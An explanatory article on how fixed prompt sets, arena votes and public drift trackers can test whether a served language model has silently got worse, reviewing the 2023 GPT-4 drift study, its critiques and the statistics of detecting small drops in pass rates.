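# Fixed Prompt Sets and Arena Rankings as Tests of Whether a Language Model Has Got Worse

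## What can a fixed prompt set show about a model that seems to have got worse?

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers written requests, called prompts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own computers. Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, while software developers send prompts from their own programs through a programming interface (an API), at an address called an endpoint. Either way, the company can change what it runs at any time. A silent change is one the company makes to a served model, or to the software around it, without telling users. After most large releases, some users become convinced that a silent change has made the model worse. One way to check is to use a fixed prompt set, which is a list of prompts, with a rule for grading the answers, that somebody keeps unchanged and runs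 repeatedly.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on September 3, 2026, is a recent case. On launch day, Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, singled out its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI 3, a six-month-old public test for comparing models. Less than two weeks later, early praise had given way to complaints of "lowered intelligence", according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Users writing in Chinese seemed to be the most affected, and many believed that OpenAI was passing their prompts to a cheaper model.

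The complaints had some basis. On September 12 Tibo, the product lead for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, listed faults that the team had found and fixed with users' help, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Some "skills", reusable instructions that dated from earlier models, were loading too often or keeping Astra from checking its own work. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make Astra stop early or reply to an old message, and affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured engines, the server programs that run the model, had measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled. But a fault already present at launch would explain only bad answers, not a later decline.

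During an earlier wave of complaints in July 2023, when users were calling GPT-4 "lazier" and "dumber", OpenAI's vice-president for product, Peter Welinder, denied that the company had made the model dumber. He offered a different explanation, hypothesising that with heavier use "you start noticing issues you didn't see before" (quoted in TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities*).

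This is a good hypothesis, and it is easy to extend. People post their successes in the first days because failures with a new model attract little interest. They also give it problems the old model got stuck on, and a lucky second try looks like progress. Mistakes in code from the first week may not surface until the second. These effects could produce a wave of disappointment with a model that had not changed. A real fault produces the same wave, so we cannot tell the two apart from complaints alone.

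### Why impressions cannot decide the matter

People who use a model every day give it different tasks each day. If its answers are worse on Tuesday than on Monday, Tuesday's tasks may have been harder. Most users also have no baseline, which is an earlier score to compare with later ones, and rely instead on their memory of being impressed.

Chance can also make an unchanged model seem to get worse. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of the tasks a person brings to it, and the person brings ten a day. Even if the model stays the same, it will succeed at nine or ten tasks on about one day in seven, and at five or fewer on about one day in seven. A user whose first day was one of the good ones will probably see a decline soon afterwards and sincerely report it.

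The way people use a model also changes. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated reports that Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found a number of small faults and no single large one. But a growing share of sessions relied on compaction, in which the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long and starts afresh from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that results get worse as compactions accumulate within a session. Users had also been connecting more outside tools. So some users may well have been getting worse answers from a model whose abilities had stayed the same.

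### One run, step by step

The tester sends the first prompt to an endpoint, specifying either a snapshot (a dated, frozen version of a model) or a product name whose underlying model can change. The tester records this choice and every setting.

The model composes its answer a fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random from the likelier candidates. The same prompt can therefore yield a right answer at noon and a wrong one a minute later, so a careful tester sends each prompt several times. A grader then decides whether each answer is good. The grader may be an answer key, a program that runs the code the model has written, a person, or another model. With $n$ prompts and $k$ attempts at each, the pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks correct:

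$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at prompt $i$ passes and 0 if it fails.

A tester might run 200 prompts five times each in launch week and find that 820 of the 1,000 attempts pass, a baseline of 82%. If 790 pass a month later, the pass rate has fallen by three points, and the tester has to work out whether chance alone could explain the drop. Because both runs used the same prompts, the tester can also see which prompts lost passes. If the 30 lost passes are spread thinly over the whole set, the drop looks like noise or a general weakening, but if they all come from six prompts about spreadsheets, it suggests something more specific.

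Astra's users had a rough version of this. 凤凰网 recommended a few widely known prompts, including a question about the model's knowledge cutoff date and a request to draw a cormorant riding a bicycle. It helps that the prompts are fixed, but one drawing is only one sample, there is no rule for grading it, and users who saved no cormorant drawings from launch week have nothing to compare it with.

### What can change behind one product name

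A name like "GPT-6 Astra" covers several parts that the provider can change separately. Running a fixed prompt set through the API tests some of those parts. Running the same prompts through the app or coding agent that people use tests more of them.

| Part | What it is | Test through the API | Test through the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds | Reaches them, if the product runs the same snapshot | Reaches them |
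| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model | Reaches those that handle API traffic | Reaches those that handle the product's traffic |
| Reasoning effort | The setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers | The tester usually chooses it, so a new default in the app goes unseen | Reaches the default |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation | Does not reach the app's version | Reaches it |
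| Harness | The software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory of the session | Does not reach the product's harness | Reaches it |

Providers' assurances have mostly concerned the weights and the API. Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's response to complaints about GPT-4, "The models are static there", and pointed out that "there" meant the API, not ChatGPT. Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that the file holding the Claude model never changes and that every server loads the same file and runs the same software. Both statements can be true even if a user of the app is right that something has changed.

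According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude apps, but these updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, but not the versions used in other chats, including those with web search turned on. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced an update to that model under its existing name, along with a slider for how much thought goes into each response. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counted three model sizes, six levels of reasoning effort, two speeds and two products in the GPT-5.6 release, which makes 72 combinations. The claim that GPT-5.6 got worse is hard to test until somebody specifies the combination.

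Faults in the serving layer can affect API users too. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), and listed three API services as affected while it investigated. A fixed prompt set run through those services that morning might have shown the problem.

An API test would have done badly at detecting the Astra faults. The old skills and the conversation experiment belonged to the harness, so a tester who sent bare prompts to an endpoint would have missed both. The test could have detected the misconfigured engines only if some of its prompts had passed through them, and even then the average would have hidden most of the damage. If 2% of prompts had gone to bad engines, and the pass rate there had dropped by 20 percentage points, the overall pass rate would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points.

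Testing only the finished product doesn't show why its score fell, because the cause could be any of the five parts. An app may also add its memory of earlier chats or enrol the tester in an experiment. Running the same prompts through both the product and the API is more informative. If the product's score falls and the API's holds steady, the weights become a less likely cause, and the harness, the system prompt or the default effort a more likely one. OpenAI's engineers could go further in 2025 because they could vary one part at a time. As Tibo described it, they ran their tests on each type of hardware, on successive versions of the Codex program and on two months of prompt changes. They withdrew some older machines that did slightly worse, and found that the prompt changes had done no harm.

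### The output changed, the score changed, the quality changed

People who argue about a decline often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

A change in output is the easiest thing to show with a fixed prompt set, but it is the weakest evidence that a model has got worse. Two answers to the same prompt will usually differ even if the model hasn't changed, and even a lasting difference may be harmless. For example, when Tibo and colleagues tested version 0.45 of the Codex program, they found equal performance on a number of tests with about 10% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

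A score can also change without any change in quality. If a grader checks for a number on the last line of each answer, and a model starts ending its answers with a friendly sentence, the pass rate will collapse even though the arithmetic is as good as before. The change is a nuisance for anyone whose own software reads that last line, but it does not show that the model has lost any ability.

Users worry more about the reverse case, a decline that the prompt set misses. The 2025 investigation found a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A grader that runs the code and ignores the surrounding prose would have passed those answers. Other complaints are vaguer. *GPT-5.6 High/Very High now feels like performative reasoning rather than deep reasoning*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reported that depth "increasingly feels replaced by breadth" and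 judgment by explanation, even though the model remained active and fluent. No answer key covers this complaint, which may reflect a real loss or Welinder's effect.

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. A person who steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute should get the same number each time. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Someone who uses the scale to track fitness, and who replaces fat with muscle over a winter, will get repeatable readings that don't show the improvement. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high can still track changes in weight, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another.

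More prompts and more attempts make a fixed prompt set's pass rate more reliable, but not more valid. A thousand school arithmetic problems can give a very steady pass rate that has little to do with whether the model still writes a sensible legal memo.

### The case for fixed public sets

The case for publishing a fixed prompt set and running it on a schedule is strong. Every run uses the same prompts, which removes the largest source of confusion in users' impressions, the changing mix of tasks. The runs also supply a baseline that memory cannot, but somebody has to start early, because nobody outside the provider can measure a version once it has been replaced and is no longer served. Daily runs also show roughly when any drop happened, so users can compare the date with release notes and status pages.

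Since the prompts and the grading rule are public, anyone can rerun the test, including from different places. This could help check, for example, the suspicion that OpenAI served Chinese-speaking users a weaker Astra. Twenty people in several countries could put the same prompts to the same product on the same day and compare pass rates by country and language of the account. A gap should appear if the suspicion was right, and finding none in a large enough test would make it much less plausible.

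Most importantly, a fixed prompt set lets outsiders test a model without taking the provider's word. Companies do not always know that something is wrong. The Codex team began its 2025 investigation with no immediate evidence of a problem in its usage or headline product figures, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since confirmed real drops, in Claude and in GPT-5.6. A company's published scores are also a poor baseline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's benchmark results after first posting them on September 3. There may be innocent reasons for such corrections, but outsiders need the prompts, the grading rule and the raw answers to check a revised figure. The same record protects the provider, because steady scores during a month of angry posts are better evidence for Welinder's hypothesis than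 any denial from the company.

The other test people use is the arena, a site where visitors enter their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. Voting needs no answer key, so it can reflect tone, clarity or good judgment, which a fixed prompt set tends to miss. But the prompts vary, and because the ratings come from comparisons between models, they depend on the opponents as well as on the model itself.

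## What did the 2023 study of GPT-4 find, and did it show a decline?

In July 2023, during the wave of complaints about GPT-4, the computer scientists Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, the first well-known test of whether a model had got worse. They sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Their most striking result was that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of a list of prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and other journalists declared that it was.

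The study doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse. Its behaviour changed a lot between the two snapshots, but the sharp drop in its score on primes came mostly from the choice of numbers. A similar drop on code became an improvement once the researchers removed the formatting around the code.

### Two snapshots, eight tasks

The first version of the paper covered four tasks: recognising primes, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The revised version, from later in 2023, covered eight. The *Harvard Data Science Review* had published the study by March 2024 (Price, *Journal Article*, 2024). The percentage scores below come from the revised version.

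| Task | Prompts | What the grader counted | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | 1,000 | Right answers | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Exactly right counts | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers, as judged by the authors | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Questions answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | 94.3 → 96.7 |
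| Questions needing several searches | 7,405 | Exact matches with the key | 1.2 → 37.8 | 22.8 → 14.0 |
| Writing code | 50 | Programs that ran and passed tests | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Right answers | 86.6 → 82.1 | 54.3 → 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exactly right grids | 24.6 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 14.3 |

GPT-4's figure fell on six of the eight tasks, and GPT-3.5's rose on six. But a lower figure is not always worse. The sensitive questions included a request for ways to make money by breaking the law, so a model that answers fewer of them is safer. On the opinion survey, the June GPT-4 often declined to answer because it had no personal opinions, and some users would prefer that.

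Chen and colleagues sent every prompt through OpenAI's API with the default system prompt, so despite the paper's title, they did not test the ChatGPT app, which most of the complaints were about. They compared two dated snapshots and did not look for changes within either one. A developer who requested the March snapshot by name would have kept getting it until OpenAI retired it.

They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer, to 0.1, which is low. To see how much randomness remained, they gave GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. The March version disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions and the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between the two versions. Some real change had clearly taken place. They gave no such rates for GPT-4. This hardly matters for a fall of 48 points, but it does matter for a gain of under three points on visual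 puzzles. (How many runs it takes to trust a small difference is a question for the next section.)

### Five hundred primes

The researchers asked the model whether a number such as 17077 was prime, and told it to think step by step and finish with yes or no. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime.

Suppose a model can't tell primes from other numbers at all and answers "prime" every time. It scores 100% on this list. If an update changes its default answer to "composite" (the word for a number that has smaller factors), it scores 0%. The model has lost no ability, because it had none to lose. On a balanced list, half prime and half composite, the score is the average of the accuracy on each half:

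$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{prime}} + a_{\text{composite}}}{2}$$

The model that always answers "prime" scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, and so does the one that always answers "composite", so switching from one default answer to the other no longer affects the score.

For the revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. They also gave counts of each kind of answer, so the new scores can be split into one for primes and one for composites.

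| | Primes it got right | Composites it got right | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The column for primes still contains GPT-4's original headline figures. The new column shows that the June GPT-4 labelled nearly every number composite. Its score of 51.1% is about what random guessing would produce.

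But the revised test still shows a fall of 33 points, from 84% to 51%. Did GPT-4 lose some real skill at arithmetic?

The balanced list probably doesn't show a decline, because it has a subtler version of the same fault. About 67% of composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to rule them out as primes. Among the other numbers on the list, there are about three primes to every composite, so a guess of "prime" is usually right. A model that ruled out the numbers it could by last digit and guessed "prime" for the rest would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. If it guessed "composite" for the rest instead, its score would drop to 50%, even though it could still recognize even numbers as well as before.

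This arithmetic doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. The authors read eight of its March answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions correct. But in one of their own examples, the March model wrote that 3 does not divide 4323, which is 3 × 1441, and then answered that 4323 is prime.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had already run a better test for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their AI as Normal Technology rebuttal of the first version. They generated 500 composites in the same range, each the product of two primes and none with a factor below 30, so the last digit didn't reveal that they were composite. The March GPT-4 almost always answered that they were prime and the June GPT-4 almost always answered that they were composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor called all four versions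 "equally awful". They also read the published March answers and found that the model would typically list every divisor it needed to check and then assert that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

### The missing working

The result on the happy-number task, added in the revision, is much harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For each of the 500 prompts, the model had to count the happy numbers in a short range, so the answer could be anything from zero to four.

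In March, GPT-4 wrote out its working, averaging 2,163.5 characters per answer, and got 83.6% right. In June its answers averaged 10 characters, enough for only a number in the box that the prompt asked for, and 35.2% were right. It answered 1 on about three-quarters of the prompts. The right answer was 1 about a third of the time, so the June model did little better than it would have by always answering 1.

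The March model could not have scored 83.6% just by defaulting to yes or no. It must have been doing much of the arithmetic, and by June it had stopped. Chen and colleagues also ran the prompts without the instruction to think step by step, and the June model did slightly better, scoring 32.0% to the March model's 27.0%. Adding the instruction raised the March model's score by 56.6 points and the June model's by 3.2.

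On primes, too, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. They thought it made little difference on that task, because the working the model wrote out had mostly not affected its answers. Their critique came out before the happy-number results, where the working clearly did make a difference.

### Code that would not run

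For the code task, Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest problems rated "easy" on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, which lowered the risk that the models had learned the answers in training. The researchers prompted the models for code only and submitted each response, unedited, to LeetCode's automatic judge.

In March GPT-4 returned only code, but in June it tended to put three backticks and the word "python" above the code and three more backticks below it. Chat apps use these marks to display code in a box, but in Python they are a syntax error, so the program doesn't run. The revised paper reports the share of programs that the judge accepted with and without the extra text.

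| | As the model returned it | With the extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

After the repair, the fall of 42 percentage points becomes a rise of 18. Outsiders had also noticed this. *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, relayed a regrading of the published answers in which LeetCode accepted 26 of 50 programs from March, 5 from June, and 35 from June after the repair. The nine additional accepted programs are weak evidence that GPT-4 had got better at programming, but they are certainly no sign that it had got worse.

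Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. They were wrong, because the judge accepts a program only if it passes the tests. A reader corrected them in the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil (2023). The same reader also objected that the paper did include composite numbers, but was quoting the revised version. Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about the code still holds, since the June answers failed because of their formatting.

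Formatting could also exaggerate the newer model's improvement. On the questions that needed several searches, GPT-4's score appeared to rise from 1.2% for the March model to 37.8% for the newer one. The researchers had connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a software framework that let it search Wikipedia but required every reply to be in a particular format. In one March example, GPT-4 correctly worked out that two politicians were both Democrats, but its reply was in the wrong format and the software returned an error. So the March model was probably much better at these questions than 1.2% suggests.

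The study also tested how well GPT-4 followed instructions on their own. One prompt asked for yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's rate of compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. However, the study's example of a June failure is an answer that was in brackets but began with a capital letter, and counting that as worse applies a very strict standard. Combined instructions gave more convincing evidence of a decline. GPT-4's scores moved by at most four points on three simple formatting instructions given one at a time, but its score fell by 24 points when the prompt asked it both to remove quotation marks and to add a comma to each word. In the study's example of a combined instruction, GPT-4 clearly failed to do what the user asked, putting a comma after every letter.

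### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor based their objection on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A capability is something a model can do if it gets a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with the prompt it actually gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which is so expensive that companies never repeat it for a given model. Companies then regularly adjust the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and can bring out a capability or suppress it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's capabilities to stay about the same while its behaviour varied, and everything in the 2023 study fitted that. In slides from a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that they had found no evidence of lost capability, but that "slightly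 different prompts" were now needed to bring it out.

The view that GPT-4's capability was unchanged holds up very well for code, because the answers showed the capability without any change to the prompt. It also holds for primes, where the model had little capability in the first place. For happy numbers we can't be sure. The June model may well have been able to do the sums if a prompt had made it write them out, and its slightly better score without the instruction suggests this. But the study compared only two wordings, and neither got the June model to show its working, so the results fit an unchanged capability but don't rule out a loss.

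The researchers made weaker claims than the headlines. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Matei Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose. Zou's explanation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He told Fortune (2023) that tuning a model to do better on some tasks can have "a lot of unintended consequences" for others. In a July 20 update to a blog post, OpenAI also conceded that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most of its metrics had improved.

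The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a capability is of little use to people who can't access it. One commenter on their post pointed out that users care about what the model returns and can only infer its capability from that. Zou told VentureBeat that if a company's software relies on a model's output, a sudden change in behaviour "can break the pipeline". Willison was sceptical that GPT-4 had declined, but he too asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

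Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 to label 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with one that included two worked examples. Two developers with the same task could therefore have correctly reported opposite results from the same update, depending on which prompt they used.

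Narayanan and Kapoor accepted all this, granting in their post that it is "little comfort" to a frustrated user to hear that the capability still exists, and that deployed code might break. So the dispute is mostly about which claim the numbers support. For a developer whose program passed GPT-4's output straight to Python, the fall from 52% to 10% was the right figure, and the update caused serious failures until somebody added a line to strip the backticks. For someone reading the code in a chat window, the rise from 52% to 70% was more accurate. Neither figure measures whether ChatGPT had become lazier at writing essays.

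### What later tests do differently

The code result is still cited incompletely. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite the fall from 52% to 10% as evidence of what silent updates can do, but omit the 70% figure. They also write that the fall happened without any version change, although the study compared two dated snapshots. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites the study for the safer claim that deployed models change over time, often without notice to users.

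In their own small trial, though, Chishti and colleagues avoided the problem. They wrote 25 prompts, ran each three to five times on several Claude models, and assessed separately whether the code worked, whether the format was right and whether the output followed instructions such as "code-only". The database and login functions were consistent across models while the formatted output varied more, a difference that a single pass rate would have obscured.

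Public trackers, which run fixed prompt sets on a schedule, now also separate format from correctness. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a coding test that runs every four hours, with seven tasks and seven attempts at each. The projects' own tests grade the code. Correctness counts for most of the score, and the tracker records format separately. If the June 2023 update happened today, a tracker like this should show that format failed while the code's correctness held steady or improved.

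Researchers have been slower to adopt balanced items. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments that Ma and colleagues used were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt they tried. Their accuracy figures therefore depend heavily on how readily each model called a comment toxic. However, they saw similar results with F1, which penalizes a model more for missing the rare cases. A simpler safeguard is to report accuracy separately for each correct answer, as in the split of the primes above.

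Chen and colleagues' most useful decision was probably to publish every prompt and every answer. Without the answers, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have seen that the March model was skipping its divisions, and nobody outside could have stripped the backticks and graded the programs again. Saved answers also remain available after the snapshot that produced them is gone. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a small, similar tracker that runs seven prompts six times a day, posts the results in a public code repository and flags each prompt that a model used to get right and now gets wrong. Flagging individual prompts is useful because an average can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

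Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the 2023 study's repeated opinion survey the closest published counterpart to his own null test, which compares a model with itself and should find no difference. But he points out that neither this study nor later ones like it report the smallest change they could have detected.

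## How many runs does it take to see a real drop?

The smallest change that a fixed prompt set can detect, the figure Kaplan found missing, depends mostly on the number of runs. To have a good chance of noticing that a pass rate has fallen from 58% to 55%, a tester needs about 4,300 runs before the change and another 4,300 after it. At 50 runs a day, those 8,600 runs would take nearly six months.

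MarginLab, a company that tests Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a public tracker based on fifty runs a day. In late January 2026 the tracker showed a drop of about four percentage points over the past month, reported as statistically significant. The result set off a long argument on Hacker News, a forum for programmers (a copy of the thread is on frontpage). Whether the drop was significant depends on how one treats the baseline.

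### Fifty tasks a day

MarginLab takes its tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of programming problems in which an agent has to change existing code and automated tests check whether the change works. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab runs a selected subset of 50 each day and combines the results by week and by month. It uses Claude Code's own command-line program with no custom harness, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, so the test covers Claude Code's harness as well as the model.

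The tracker treats each task as the toss of a weighted coin, which comes up "pass" with some fixed probability $p$. The pass rate over $n$ tosses then has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 28 of the day's 50 tasks pass, the pass rate is 56% and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the margin is about 14 points either way. Claude Code's true pass rate that day could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

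Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes four times as many runs. For the later Opus 4.6 model, MarginLab's page gave thresholds of 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for 1,400 runs, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. (The formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6 at a pass rate of 56%, so the two longer windows seem to use a slightly tighter rule.) The daily chart can't show whether a model has dropped four points, but it would still show if a model suddenly failed almost everything. Commenters on Hacker News were therefore a little harsh when they complained that a daily figure with a 14-point margin was meaningless.

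Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, the test on which SWE-Bench-Pro is modelled, made the same complaint and proposed running 300 tasks instead of 50, repeating them five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs would shrink the daily margin to about 2 points. MarginLab's developer estimates that 50 tasks cost roughly $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so Press's version would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

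### The alarm of January 2026

The January alarm came from the longer window, in which the pass rate was 54% over 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. The standard error of the 54% is about 1.95 points, which gives a margin of error of 3.8 points. The four-point drop was just larger than that, so the tracker flagged it as significant.

This calculation treats the 58% as exact. A commenter called crazygringo objected in the frontpage thread that the tracker seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two measurements. If the baseline also came from a sample, it has a standard error of its own, and the two combine:

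$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 655 runs on each side, the margin for the difference grows to 5.4 points, so the four-point drop falls within it. An unchanged model would show a gap of at least four points, in either direction, about one time in seven. If the baseline had only 250 runs, the margin would be 7.2 points.

The objection is correct if the baseline was an ordinary sample, which it very likely was, since even Anthropic could only estimate Claude Code's true pass rate on these tasks by running them. Even the weaker version of the result was uncertain, because the published percentages were rounded. The unrounded drop could have been anywhere from three to five points, so it may have been above or below the 3.8-point margin.

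It isn't clear how MarginLab arrived at its 58% baseline. One commenter asked and got no reply in the thread. Another noted that the chart began on January 8, though Opus 4.5, the model it tracked, had come out in late November, and wondered whether January 8 had been an unusually good day. A third thought MarginLab had probably just started testing then, which seems more likely. Even so, a tracker that happens to start in a lucky week will set its baseline too high, and ordinary results will then look like a drop, as they would to a user whose first day was a good one. The safest rule is to fix the length of the baseline period before looking at any results and to publish the number of runs in it.

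Then Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, joined the thread and reported that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and reversed the change on January 28. This is only weak evidence that the tracker was right, because three days at 50 runs a day is 150 of the 655 runs. To pull the total down from 58% to 54%, the pass rate on those days would have had to average about 40%. One commenter quoted a recent daily reading of 50%, and three days at that level would have lowered the total by less than two points. So the fault could explain part of the drop, and chance could easily explain the rest. Thariq did not say how badly the fault had affected coding tasks, or that it had caused the tracker's alarm.

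### Minimum detectable effect

A significance margin is the smallest measured drop that we would not attribute to chance. People planning a test also need to know how large a true drop must be for the test to usually detect it, and this is always larger than the margin. If the true drop equals the margin, the measured drop will fall below the margin about half the time, and the test will miss it.

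Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the test catches a true drop of the chosen size four times out of five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest drop for which that holds. For two separate samples of $n$ runs each, the number required is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a drop from 58% to 55%, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.491 and the denominator is 0.03², which gives about 4,300 runs on each side. The table uses the same formula for other sample sizes, starting from a pass rate of 58%.

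| Runs on each side | Time on each side at 50 a day | Significant drop if the baseline is exact | Significant drop if the baseline is a sample of the same size | True drop caught four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.7 points | 19.3 points | 27 points |
| 350 | 1 week | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 4,300 | 12 weeks | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

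Comparing one day with the day before would reliably detect only a very large drop. Comparing one week with the week before would detect a drop of about ten points, which users would probably notice on their own. To detect a three-point drop, MarginLab would need about 12 weeks of an unchanged Claude Code followed by about 12 weeks of a worse one. That may well be longer than Anthropic leaves either the model or the harness unchanged. The 8,600 runs required would cost $17,000 to $26,000, at $2 to $3 each.

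A silent change that lasts only three days is even harder to detect. Even if the baseline is known exactly, the 150 runs from those days have a margin of error of about 8 points, and the true drop would have to be about 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

With 655 runs on each side, the minimum detectable effect is 7.7 points. A test of that size would probably miss a five-point decline, so a provider can't cite the tracker's finding of "no significant change" as proof that the model hasn't got worse.

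### Using the same tasks twice

All of these figures assume that the samples are independent, like separate sets of coin tosses. A fixed prompt set is better because it uses the same tasks before and after.

If an agent always passes the same 25 tasks in a set of 50 and always fails the other 25, its pass rate will be exactly 50% every day, yet the formula will still give a margin of 14 points. That margin correctly describes how far the score on these 50 tasks might be from the score on all the tasks that could have been chosen. If we only want to know whether the agent has changed on these 50, that uncertainty doesn't matter, because every run uses the same tasks.

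All the Noises, a site that breaks down the noise in model scores, reports a total standard error of 5.4 points for one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a pass rate of 64.2%. The choice of tasks contributed 5.1 points and the variation between runs only 1.7 (the errors combine as squares, so 5.1² + 1.7² is about 5.4²). A tester who repeats the same tasks has to worry mainly about the 1.7 points from variation between runs.

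To take advantage of this, the tester pairs each task's result before the suspected change with the same task's result after it. Pairs in which both attempts passed or both failed drop out of the comparison. What remains are the tasks that went from pass to fail and those that went from fail to pass, and the net drop is the difference between the two groups. If $d$ is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ, the number of pairs needed is roughly

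$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If 20% of tasks change outcome, a three-point fall means that about 11.5% went from pass to fail and 8.5% went from fail to pass. Detecting that fall takes about 1,700 pairs of runs, compared with 4,300 runs on each side without pairing, or about 60% fewer runs.

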